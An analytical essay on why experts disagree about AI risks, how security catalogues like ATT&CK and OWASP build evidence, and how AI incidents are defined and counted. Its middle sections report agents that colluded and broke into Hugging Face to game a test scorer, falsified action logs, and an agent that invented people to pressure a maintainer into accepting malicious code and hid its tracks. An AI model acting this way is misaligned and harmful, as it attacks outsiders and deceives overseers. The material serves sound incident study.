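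Saeri and colleagues had to make their own scale for their survey. It has five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, and covers ten areas of harm, including physical injury, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms. A catastrophe means, for example, more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in losses. The researchers first set the financial line at 10 billion dollars, but a pilot showed that some existing harms already cost more than that each year. They raised the line to 100 billion but left the level below, "severe", ending at 10 billion, so a failure that costs 50 billion dollars falls between the two levels.

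That gap would be easy to close, but making the levels match across kinds of harm is much harder. The scale counts both a permanent authoritarian regime and a million deaths as catastrophic, though Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such a regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths. CVSS also combines different kinds of harm, such as damage to confidentiality and availability, but its users have accepted the same arbitrary constants for doing so.

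### Attempts to rank the scenarios

In 2021 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked researchers on AI safety and governance which of five kinds of catastrophe was most likely, assuming that AI had caused one. The five included a single superintelligent system that takes over, many systems that gradually gain influence, a war that AI makes worse, and other misuse of AI. The survey went to 135 people, and 75 replied. They disagreed considerably about which scenario was most likely, had little confidence in their own answers, and gave a good deal of probability to scenarios outside the five. The respondents worked on the subject at a small number of organisations and knew each other's arguments, so unfamiliarity can't have been the main cause of their disagreement.

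Saeri and colleagues asked a wider group about a wider set of risks. Their 272 experts came from 37 countries and took part in a Delphi study, a survey in repeated rounds in which participants see one another's anonymous answers and reasons and can revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. For each risk in their own area, experts spread 100 points over the five levels of severity to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030, supposing that nobody took new precautions. These five risks came out as most severe:

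| Risk | Mean severity, from 1 to 5 | Average probability of catastrophe (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) |

The order of these five risks means little, because the first and fifth are 0.05 points apart on a five-point scale and all five intervals for catastrophe overlap. The second row, a race between companies, is also a different kind of risk, since it does harm mainly by making companies careless about the others.

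The experts also each chose the three risks, out of all 24, that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by concentration of power at 23.5%. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%, so the top risk was chosen about twice as often as chance would predict, but nearly three quarters of the experts left it out. The ranking by worry also differed from the ranking by severity. Excessive reliance on AI came eighth by worry and twentieth by severity, which may be because experts answered the worry question for every field and the severity question only for their own.

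The percentages also need caution. The estimated 21.5% chance of catastrophe within five years may be too high, because people who volunteer for a survey of AI risks may be more worried than their colleagues, and specialists often give extreme events higher probabilities than practised forecasters do. Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments where estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, but those tournaments used a stricter definition of catastrophe. In one, a catastrophe had to kill 800 million people, compared with one million in the survey.

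Readers also can't work out the missing weight *w* for misuse from the survey. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from both criminals and a system with aims of its own, and an expert who rated it highly may have had either in mind. The taxonomy has a separate entry for misaligned AI, meaning a system whose goals conflict with what people intend, and experts gave it about a 17% chance of catastrophe. Nobody can add that to part of the 21.5% without knowing how each expert divided the two.

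### Why two groups stayed apart

In a Forecasting Research Institute study of what lay behind such differences, Josh Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The study was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to identify what divides them. The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mostly forecasters with excellent records, put it at 0.12%.

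The participants looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change somebody's estimate. One of the best was whether, before 2030, an independent evaluator would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that answering one of the top short-term cruxes should narrow the gap of twenty percentage points by only about one point. Neither group moved far towards the other during the project. When the organisers asked about a broader set of disasters over the next thousand years, the medians were 40% for the concerned and 30% for the sceptics.

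Much of the disagreement was therefore about speed. The sceptics also expected serious trouble from AI, but later and more slowly, with time to respond. The study was small and chose participants because they disagreed, so it can't show how common either view is. But it suggests that one impressive test result is unlikely to bring the two sides together.

### Five sources of disagreement

Some disagreements come from *missing data*, and these are the easiest to settle. For example, someone could count how often criminals use AI to find software flaws. Saeri and colleagues attribute their experts' differences about who is exposed to which risk largely to missing data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* traces disagreement about loss of control to differing predictions about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them. Tests can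 help with all three, but unequally. A test can show that a model is able to switch off a monitor, but it is harder to establish whether the model would do so in ordinary use, because models now often recognise when they are being tested.

Disagreements over *rival causal models* are harder to resolve, because two people can accept the same result and draw different conclusions from it. In laboratory tests that the Report describes, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some disabled a simulated monitor and then gave false accounts of what they had done. Somebody who expects AI systems to resist control can take this as an early sign of resistance. A sceptic can answer that the models did as they were told. More evidence helps only if it separates the two explanations, as running the same test without the phrase "at all costs" could. Better estimates are also little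 use to someone who rejects the steps in a scenario, and Jackson and colleagues find that, for catastrophic risks, specialists contest both the steps and the numbers attached to them.

Evidence can't settle disagreements that come from *different definitions*. For example, no experiment will show whether a hospital that can't do without its AI systems has lost control of them. A standards committee could set the definition, as FIRST does for CVSS. Wunder and colleagues' results suggest that this would not end the confusion, but researchers could at least measure how much remained.

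Some disagreement comes from *different values* and would remain even if everyone had the same facts and definitions. Saeri and colleagues think their experts disagreed about responsibility largely for this reason. A company that rents out computing power may have made a disaster possible without having any say in the model that caused it, and how much blame it deserves depends on people's values. Values also determine how many deaths someone would consider as bad as the end of free elections.

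Disagreements about *time horizons* mix facts with values. People can disagree about whether a disaster will happen by 2030 or by 2100, which is a hard factual question, and about whether to spend this year's budget on a danger that may be decades away, which is a value judgment. The Delphi study looked only five years ahead so that experts could reason from visible trends. That limit is sensible, but it gives less weight to slow failures and would barely capture the hospital that takes fifteen years to become helpless.

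### How deep the disagreement goes

There is a good case that the disagreement is exaggerated. Five documents from two governments and three companies all include biological and chemical weapons, and all deal with cyber offence in some form. Experts from more than 30 countries and international bodies advised on a single report about the science. Agreement is also greater on what to do. Someone who fears bioweapons and someone who fears runaway agents can both support an outside audit. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts, in fields from critical infrastructure to discrimination, about 27 possible precautions. The experts judged many of them both effective and feasible, and three stood out: sharing incident reports, having outsiders audit a model before release, and assessing its risks beforehand. In the Delphi study, experts in nearly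 every field of risk assigned developers of general-purpose models high responsibility for dealing with it.

Agreement on precautions can be enough until an auditor has to decide what to test. A list of popular precautions does not help an auditor with money for only one thorough investigation choose between the bioweapon and the runaway agent. The survey also recorded only what experts believed, and did not measure whether any of the precautions worked.

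The case that the disagreement is deep rests mostly on loss of control. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some experts find it plausible that such a failure could end in human extinction, while others think AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The report concluded, on evidence from before December 2025, that systems were not yet capable of causing loss of control, so both groups could accept that finding and still disagree about the future. In the Delphi study, the experts' typical severity scores were close together, but their estimates of the probability of catastrophe differed sharply. They differed more on misalignment, dangerous capabilities and concentration of power, which have no historical record on which to base an estimate, than on risks like cybercrime, which have one. These differences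 remained after three rounds in which the experts read one another's reasons.

Even so, people who disagree about the risk of extinction may agree about what to test. A sceptic who puts that risk at 0.12% may still want to know whether an agent will lock a technician out of a hospital's computers, because a lockout would be expensive even if it came nowhere near causing extinction. Both sides could add this case to a common list today if they described the event without first having to agree on whether to call it loss of control, though they would still disagree about how much of the budget it deserves. The claim that researchers have no consensus is about right for loss of control, but too strong for AI-assisted bioweapons and cyberattacks, since most of the official lists already include both.

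## Observed adversaries

An adversary counts as observed if somebody has seen it do something and other people can check the report. CL0P, the group behind the MOVEit break-ins, meets both conditions. CISA and the FBI published the steps it took, and any MOVEit customer could search its own server for the file the group had planted. If a company caught an intruder and kept quiet, the intruder would meet only the first condition, and other companies would have no evidence to base an agreement on.

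### How a technique enters ATT&CK

MITRE's analysts normally add a technique once they have evidence that attackers use it. Strom and colleagues list the accepted sources, which include malware samples, threat intelligence reports, conference talks and social media posts. An entry that links a technique to a particular group must cite a public source so that readers can judge the claim. The analysts consider whether the source has been reliable before, whether others corroborate it, whether its reasoning has gaps, and even whether it contains spelling mistakes. They should not guess at missing details. If a report states only that an intruder's program communicated through web traffic, an analyst should not assume that it used the usual port, because some intruders pick an unusual one.

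The rule has exceptions, because the design paper recognises four grades of evidence:

| Grade | What MITRE's analysts know | What they need before adding the technique |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | Public sources describe attackers using it | A reliable source |
| Reported, non-public | Only private sources describe attackers using it | Public evidence that the technique exists |
| Underreported | Attackers probably use it, but the evidence is circumstantial or too sensitive to share | A judgement that the source is credible |
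| Unreported | Nobody has reported an attacker using it, though researchers may have published it | A judgement that it is useful and likely |

The last grade allows techniques that nobody has seen an attacker use, so ATT&CK was never purely a record of observed attacks. Strom and colleagues justify including them by noting that attackers have taken up published research before. The catalogue that Ee and colleagues proposed for advanced AI resembles ATT&CK in this respect, because it would also include attacks that research suggests are possible.

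After accepting the evidence, the analysts decide whether the behaviour needs its own entry. This depends largely on whether defenders would detect or block it differently from the techniques already in the catalogue. Strom and colleagues give the example of SQL injection, the type of flaw in MOVEit. Attackers exploit it often, but defenders detect and prevent its variants in much the same ways, and it is one of many ways to exploit a faulty internet-facing program. Strom and colleagues therefore file it under the existing entry T1190, which CISA's analysts later used to label the MOVEit break-in.

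The rule ends many disputes because analysts only have to establish whether somebody has used an attack, which is easier than deciding whether it is a serious danger. Two analysts can argue for years about the danger of a clever attack, but a report can settle whether it has been used, even if they still disagree about how much it matters. Strom and colleagues, who built ATT&CK, call this grounding in evidence "foundational" to how the security community saw and used the framework. They are hardly neutral, but the explanation is plausible. Security companies still disagree about which break-ins are the work of the same group, and ATT&CK lists the rival names side by side.

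The catalogue mostly leaves out methods nobody has noticed, and it reflects the gaps in what people publish. Most of the incidents that organisations discover never become public, and there are fewer reports of persistent attackers on Linux and Mac systems than on Windows, so a short list of Linux attacks may only mean that fewer people reported them. A bank whose attackers mostly repeat themselves can tolerate these omissions, but they are a much bigger problem for someone who worries about a failure that might happen only once.

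### Criminals who use AI

Investigators have already observed adversaries using AI for computer crime. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned from its Claude models for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic had found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations. The researchers summarised what each account had done, identified the attack techniques, and matched them to the version of ATT&CK then in use. Their 13,873 observations covered all 14 tactics in that version and 482 techniques, including sub-techniques.

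Most of these people used Claude to prepare attacks. The most common use was malware development, in 560 accounts (67%), while only 54 (6.5%) used Claude for lateral movement, which means going from one machine to others inside a network. The balance may be shifting. The share of accounts at medium risk or above, on a score Anthropic devised, rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may have contributed to the rise. The score combines the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm, so the increase does not mean successful attacks grew at the same rate.

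The 832 accounts are only some of those Anthropic banned that year. The researchers chose accounts with enough detail to identify the techniques used, which probably excludes criminals careful enough to reveal little in any one session. The sample also excludes anyone who used only another company's model. The 67% therefore describes the people Anthropic caught and could study, and may not hold for AI-assisted criminals in general.

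ATT&CK was inadequate for the most dangerous case. Guru and colleagues gave the maximum risk score of 100 to the group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. The group used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. The group stood out because it had built software around Claude that let the model carry out one stage of an attack after another and choose the next step, with little human help. ATT&CK had no entry for an AI system that runs an attack in this way. All 13,873 observations fit an ATT&CK category, but that is weak evidence that ATT&CK is complete, because the researchers were looking for ATT&CK techniques.

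The number of techniques an attacker uses was once a rough guide to their skill, but it no longer works well. In Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled attackers averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic and MITRE are discussing how MITRE's framework could cover the new behaviour.

These findings are harder for outsiders to check than a typical ATT&CK entry, because Anthropic anonymised the accounts and nobody else can confirm what their owners did. Still, the evidence would fit MITRE's grade for non-public reports, and a sceptic about runaway AI has no particular reason to doubt that criminals use Claude to write malware. The study covers only cyber activity, so it cannot explain why official lists also agree on biological weapons.

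### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In a loss-of-control scenario, the adversary would be the AI system itself. Two events in July 2026 provide the best available evidence on whether anyone has observed such an adversary.

One case began with a benchmark called ExploitGym, which tests whether AI agents can exploit software flaws they are given. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on it. Most of the relevant ones ran on an unreleased research model and a few on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. The most detailed account of what the agents did is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that tests advanced models, worked with a researcher from Redwood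 Research, another AI safety group.

The benchmark's developers estimated that 30% to 40% of the target programs could not be exploited in the way the instructions required. Agents assigned these programs looked for ways to cheat, and on 8 July some of them began leaving one another messages on an internal server. About 1,200 agents eventually used the main message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn from the result.

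On 10 July, an agent found working login details for Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. By the next afternoon, agents were running their own commands on its servers. About 700 agents took part in the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, they also downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

METR concluded that the agents broke into a company mainly to find out how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked. They had already worked out the secret codes that proved success, but they expected the scorer to check the record of their actions and disqualify them for cheating. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up that check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the codes.

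The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task. They joined because they expected it to help the other agents' research into cheating. More than 90% of the 533 agents already using the message board quickly took part. At least one refused and called the activity malicious.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several events as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. An alert on 27 June led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 5 July the company took a compromised server offline, and it resumed testing two days later, after repairs. The next day, agents found another way through. OpenAI connected its own agents to the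 break-in only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced it.

### The UK institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar surprise later that month. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve cybersecurity challenges on simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some of them aimed at real people. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

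Both of Sol's actions came from one run. Such actions occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%), one of Sol's 35 (3%) and none of the 44 runs by the other five models. These rates are rough because a single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

That agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained the project, and when somebody challenged its proposal in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Scientific American reports that AISI called this its clearest example of an agent, without specific instructions, showing sustained and potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person.

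The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI's security team did not notice unusual traffic until 28 July. It then ended all the runs within an hour. The alert came from the institute's general security monitoring, because nobody had set up real-time monitoring of the agents. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation disclosed similar behaviour on the same day AISI did.

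### Do the agents count as adversaries?

The people closest to the Hugging Face attack do not think the agents meant harm. OpenAI attributed the attack to the agents trying to solve the test. Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This may well be right, but agents can be adversaries without malice. An intruder can pursue the goals in ATT&CK, such as stealing a password or reaching another machine, for money, a government or a test score. Hugging Face's staff had to find the agents and shut them out whatever the reason for the attack.

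Motive matters more for predicting what such agents will do next. If they attacked because of impossible tasks and an imaginary examiner, OpenAI could prevent much of the behaviour by fixing the test. That would not be enough if they had a general tendency to escape supervision. METR's findings support the narrower explanation. Many agents experimented with falsifying the record of their actions, but in the cases METR saw, they reasoned only about fooling the automatic scorer, never people. But METR had agreed not to investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, so a broader tendency remains possible.

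The test conditions weaken the evidence, more so in AISI's case. Both organisations had told the agents to attack something and had switched off safeguards that the public versions have. AISI is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people, according to a passage of its technical paper quoted by Willison (2026). If the model thought the maintainer was a character in the exercise, its lies are weaker evidence of how it would treat someone it knew was real. This doubt applies less to the agents at Hugging Face, which had noted that the attack was out of bounds. MITRE's lowest grade already includes techniques known only from published research, and an attack that reached a real company's servers is stronger evidence.

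Human mistakes also played a part. OpenAI set impossible tasks, and in a number of AISI's runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed within the rules. AISI also had not told its agents to leave outsiders alone. An intruder who benefits from someone else's mistake is normally still an intruder, and CL0P also relied on a programmer's error. But that error did not give CL0P its reason to attack, whereas OpenAI's impossible tasks seem to have given the agents theirs. AISI can partly answer the objection that human mistakes prompted the misbehavior, because in some runs its agents misbehaved even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. AISI's public summary does not give the number of such runs, so it is hard to judge how strong this answer is.

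Even if the agents were adversaries, neither event is thereby a loss of control, which requires that the operators cannot reliably stop or correct the system. AISI stopped its agents within an hour of finding out. OpenAI's case is closer to a loss of control, because its repairs in early July failed almost at once and it could not stop an attack it did not know about. It shut the evaluations down once it knew, although the clean-up took days. Some of the agents that Hugging Face locked out did not identify the lockout as an attempt to stop them. One attributed it to an overloaded service and waited. AI agents have therefore acted as intruders, but neither event shows a system continuing for long despite operators who knew what it was doing and were trying to stop it.

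### How far outsiders can check

The break-in itself is documented well enough for almost any entry in a catalogue of attacks. The victim and the operator have both published accounts, and when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, the two companies found the same stolen credentials in their separate investigations.

The account of the agents' motives is less certain. OpenAI chose the dates that the outside investigators could examine, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also points out. The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises with about 1,300 transcripts, most of them far too long for a person to read in that time. They delegated much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR caught these agents making ordinary mistakes and cannot rule out that they misled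 the investigators. The investigators also could not question the main research model because OpenAI had deactivated it.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published version. METR's private report to the company contained more than 100 verbatim passages from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed METR to publish 30 of them. METR took no payment for the work but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it estimated was worth roughly $400,000. METR admits it knew while drafting that the investigation might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, but it stands by its conclusions.

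On the other hand, METR had the intruders' reasoning, written down as they worked, which investigators of human break-ins rarely get. The agents made little effort to falsify it, even while they tried to falsify the record of their actions. One wrote that its thoughts were not necessarily logged.

### Later systems and hidden ones

A catalogue of what AI agents did in July 2026 might soon be out of date. Strom and colleagues expect ATT&CK's tactics to remain fairly stable because attackers' goals seldom change, but developers can change a model's tendencies the next time they train it. Models can also differ widely from one another. Only two of the seven in AISI's results misbehaved, one far more than the other.

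But some of the behaviour recurred. In both events, agents running on models from rival companies left messages for other agents and offered to cooperate. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left and used it to regain administrator access to one of the company's servers. Human criminals share tools in much the same way. A catalogue of such behaviour could therefore stay useful after the models that first showed it are replaced. However, both events involved cyber tests with reduced safeguards, so they are weak evidence of how agents behave when doing office work.

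It is more worrying that a capable, deceptive system might avoid observation altogether, in which case a list of observed agents may include only the clumsy ones. The agents in these two cases were not very good at escaping notice. AISI's agent set off the alarm when it used Tor, an anonymity network, to get past restrictions on GitHub, which hosted the software project. OpenAI's agents overloaded a server in early July. METR found falsified records in about 7% of the transcripts, all of them small and obvious tests, and it acknowledges that it could have missed subtler forgeries.

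Defenders have the same problem with human intruders, because some are never caught and their methods may be missing from ATT&CK. The catalogue is still useful because skilled spies and clumsy thieves both have to get in, find their way around and take something out, and many of the groups it lists use the same techniques. Studying the thieves therefore gives defenders some chance of catching the spies. Victims also notice things that others miss, as Hugging Face did while OpenAI was still unaware of the attack.

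This comparison is reassuring only up to a point. Human attackers differ in skill, so a careless one can expose a method that a careful one also uses. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on the same model. If a model became good at hiding, thousands of copies could acquire the skill at once, and there might be no careless one left to learn from. (Copies do not always behave alike, as the agent that refused to join shows, so one of them might still slip up.)

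The investigators' position is different too. There was too much material for people to read, so METR had to rely on copies of a model involved in the attack to read it.

The comparison is weakest when tests find no harmful behaviour. Good behaviour during an inspection would not lead anyone to trust the ransomware group CL0P, but AI developers use tests to help decide whether a model is safe to release. A model that hid harmful behaviour during those tests would produce the same clean results as a safe one, and those results would count as evidence for releasing it.

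### What is missing and could be built

Researchers have no common rule for what counts as an observation of dangerous AI behaviour. They could adapt MITRE's grades of evidence. One grade might cover actions against real outsiders, another actions in a test that the system may have treated as fiction, and a third behaviour that researchers deliberately provoked. Each entry could record which safeguards were off, what the instructions were, whether the task was solvable, and how many runs showed the behaviour. People who disagree about the risk of human extinction could then accept the same Hugging Face entry, though they would still disagree about what it means for the future.

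Researchers could also repeat the tests without the mistakes. If agents still attacked outsiders when every task was solvable and the instructions clearly forbade it, faulty test design would be a much weaker explanation. AISI has said it will check that its tasks are solvable and monitor agents as they run. Repeating OpenAI's test is harder because the company has locked the main model away. That is a sensible precaution, but somebody would have to arrange secure access for outside researchers.

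Investigators need better access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal for independent inquiries after serious incidents. These would establish which safeguards were active, whether agents took steps to deceive people, and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. Investigators would then try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs. METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months, and a narrower one would establish the basic facts first. One critic in the LessWrong discussion wants investigators to have the access and independence of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and suggests that the law should compel companies to cooperate after severe incidents.

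Better access would make the observed cases easier to check, but people might still miss a system that hides well. A catalogue could include such a system only on someone's judgement that the danger is plausible, as MITRE does with its "unreported" techniques.

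## Incident data

One well-documented break-in can be enough to add a technique to ATT&CK, but it doesn't show how often attackers use the technique or whether they use it more than they did last year. Those questions require counting its use, and a collection of reports alone isn't enough to do that.

Suppose two hospitals want to compare how often their AI agents cause incidents. They need a shared *definition* of an incident, or one may log every wrong answer while the other logs only deleted files. They need a *unit*, because an agent that deletes 4,000 scans in one night could count as one incident or 4,000. They need a *denominator*, such as the number of tasks the agents attempted, since ten incidents in a thousand tasks are worse than ten in a million. Their staff need a *reason to report*, or the hospital that reports more honestly will look more dangerous. And whoever sorts the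 reports must give the same kind of event the *same label* at both hospitals.

### How OWASP counts flaws

For its 2025 Top 10, OWASP asked organisations that test software to report, for each CWE type, how many applications they had tested in a given year and how many of those had the weakness at least once. Twelve named organisations and several anonymous ones sent data on more than 2.8 million applications. Most of the named ones sell security testing or tools, so they had probably already collected the numbers for their customers and could donate them with little extra work. They also did not have to admit to flaws of their own.

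The *incidence rate* is the share of tested applications found to have at least one instance of a given type of flaw. If a company tests 1,000 applications for SQL injection and finds it in 30, the rate is 3%. An application with 4,000 separate injection flaws still counts once. OWASP chose this unit because human testers tend to record a repeated flaw once, while automated tools list every instance, so a total of instances would depend heavily on whether a person or a tool did the testing.

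The average rate across several types of flaw can be lower than the share of applications with at least one of them. Suppose the company tests the same 1,000 applications for a second flaw and finds it in 50, a rate of 5%. The average of the two rates is 4%, but the share of applications with at least one of the flaws could be anywhere from 5%, if all 30 applications with the first flaw also have the second, to 8%, if no application has both.

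OWASP's published figures seem to be averages of this kind. OWASP gives a figure of 3.73% for broken access control, its top category, and describes it as the average share of tested applications with one or more of the category's 40 CWE types. But according to a blogger's summary of the OWASP data, the highest rate was 20.15%, presumably for a single type, which would be hard to explain if only 3.73% of applications had any of the 40. The same summary says that every tested application had some form of broken access control, which is arithmetically possible because 40 types averaging 3.73% each could together cover every application. A reader who took 3.73% for the share of applications with faulty access control could therefore underestimate it by a factor of more than 20.

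OWASP ranks the types in its Top 10 by how easy each is to exploit and how much damage it does, as well as by its average rate. Security misconfiguration ranks second with an average rate of 3.00%, while cryptographic failures rank fourth with 3.80%. OWASP takes the figures for ease of exploitation and damage from the CVSS scores of about 175,000 vulnerability records. It used CVSS versions 2 and 3 because version 4.0 no longer gives separate figures for the two. The expert judgements behind the old CVSS formula therefore also affect the Top 10.

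OWASP selects only eight of the ten categories from test results. Practitioners choose the other two in a survey, because test data lag behind while researchers discover a weakness, devise a test and build it into their tools, which can take years. Software supply chain failures, which come from a component or tool that somebody else made, were the top choice of half the respondents, according to SC Media. longform.social's *Software supply chain risks join the OWASP top 10 list* puts the number of experts surveyed at 221. The category had the fewest occurrences in the test data, which OWASP attributes to the difficulty of testing for it. A ranking by occurrences alone would have put it last, even though testers who looked for it found it at a higher average rate than any other category, 5.72%.

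Voters kept failures of logging and alerting on the OWASP list. These failures leave a company with no useful record or warning of an attack, and OWASP expects test data to always under-represent them.

OWASP's data records flaws that testers find in applications, whether or not anyone has exploited them, so it is not incident data in the sense needed here. A flaw in a small club's website counts as much as one in a bank's. OWASP defines each type of flaw and can report the share of tested applications that have it, but it does not count the harm these flaws cause.

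### Counting attacks

MITRE has tried to count actual attacks. For the Sightings project, its Center for Threat-Informed Defense and companies including JP Morgan Chase, HCA Healthcare and Verizon Business analysed more than a million security events recorded over 26 months, each with an ATT&CK label.

The Center acknowledges weaknesses in these data. Automated tools produced most of the events, and nobody checked those by hand. When an intruder uses a valid account to run a program through PowerShell, a Windows command tool, one analyst may label the event as PowerShell and another as misuse of a valid account. A rise in sightings of a technique may only mean that defenders have got better at detecting it. The totals also have no denominator, so a hospital can use them to see which techniques appear most often, but not to estimate how likely it is to face one.

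The Sightings analysts could add up events from a bank and a hospital chain only because both used the names in MITRE's ATT&CK. When MITRE merged Timestomp, one of the 15 most common techniques in the data, into a broader entry, the analysts had to relabel their events. CISA also released an incident reporting form on 9 November 2026 that asks about attackers' behaviour in ATT&CK's terms, so that its staff can connect incidents that look unrelated, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). A 2022 law will require critical infrastructure operators to report substantial incidents within 72 hours, but on 11 November the rule to implement it was still awaiting White House approval.

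None of the three security frameworks is based on a count of harmful events, which weakens the argument's second premise, that incident data is a cause of agreement. ATT&CK normally needs one credible report per technique, the makers of CVSS relied on their own judgement, and OWASP counts flaws. Security had shared names first, and those names made the counting possible.

### What the AI databases hold

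Public databases also record AI failures. The AI Incident Database, which the Responsible AI Collaborative maintains with reports from contributors, held 5,499 reports of 1,366 separate incidents in March 2026 (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, 2026). Its cases include a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian and a facial recognition system that contributed to a wrongful arrest. Golpayegani and colleagues count more than 2,200 incidents from media coverage in AIAAIC, a separate collection of AI "incidents and controversies". The OECD runs a monitor that finds incidents by scanning the news automatically. MIT's AI Incident Tracker classifies the entries in the AI Incident Database and does not collect its own incidents.

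All four collections therefore depend largely on what journalists notice. A wrongful arrest makes the news, but a hospital that restores its deleted scans from a backup has no reason to tell anybody. Researchers also can't add the collections together, because the same event can appear in several of them and each has its own criteria for inclusion. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near-harms. CSET's scheme for classifying AI harm requires somebody who suffered the harm, a harmful event, an AI system, and a direct link between the event and the system. If a technician stops an agent just before it deletes anything, the event qualifies for the AI Incident Database but does not count as a harm under CSET's scheme.

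The coding of incidents is even weaker. Krawczyk and colleagues find that nearly every entry in the AI Incident Database has a date, a description and an alleged deployer, but that contributors seldom fill in optional fields such as cause, intent and type of harm. A researcher can count the incidents of 2025 fairly easily, but to count those in which a system acted against its operator's instructions, they would have to read the entries or trust someone else's classification.

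The databases also don't measure how much AI is used, so they can't be used alone to calculate a rate of incidents. If they recorded 100 incidents one year and 200 the next while the use of AI tripled, the count would double but the rate would fall by a third. The count could also double just because newspapers had become more interested in AI.

### The American definition of a control incident

US officials have begun to supply the missing definition of an AI incident. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a NIST workshop in May 2026, proposes two categories. In the first, AI is the object of an attack, as when somebody steals a model or poisons its training data. In the second, AI is the subject, and its misuse or malfunction does harm. The second category is very broad and includes a criminal using a model to help make a bioweapon, a chatbot encouraging a user's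 delusions, and an agent finding a way to score well without doing its task.

On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published ten voluntary practices with a much narrower definition, for what they call an "SI control incident". ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that SI stands for "super intelligence", which an executive order directs federal agencies to write instead of "artificial intelligence". According to the National Law Review, an event qualifies if one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator has set, whether those limits define the task or keep people in charge. "Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. A "control near-miss" is an event that did not become an incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk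 of one.

NIST defines a *security incident* as an event that endangers an information system or breaks its security policy. In a security incident the system is usually the target, while in a control incident the AI system causes the problem. One event can be both, as the Hugging Face break-in was.

The hospital's agent shows where the new definition is clear and where it is not:

| Event | Control incident? |
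|---|---|
| The agent revokes the technician's access and continues to delete | Yes |
| It prepares to do so, but the technician stops it first | Near-miss, or already an incident if the preparation broke a limit |
| It does so because a criminal hid an instruction in one of the files | No, because an adversary directed it |
| It mistakes the only copies of some scans for duplicates and deletes them | Unclear |
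| Over fifteen years, the staff forget how to run the hospital without it | No |

The mistaken deletion is hard to classify because the definition includes *implicit* policies. The hospital never wrote down that the agent must not delete the only copy of a scan. One analyst may consider this rule an implicit policy, while another may see the deletion as an error within the permitted task. Analysts may also disagree about what counts as "significant". Wunder and colleagues found that experienced people disagreed over a single CVSS question, so it would be wise to have a few hundred people apply the definition to a dozen case descriptions before anyone relies on the totals.

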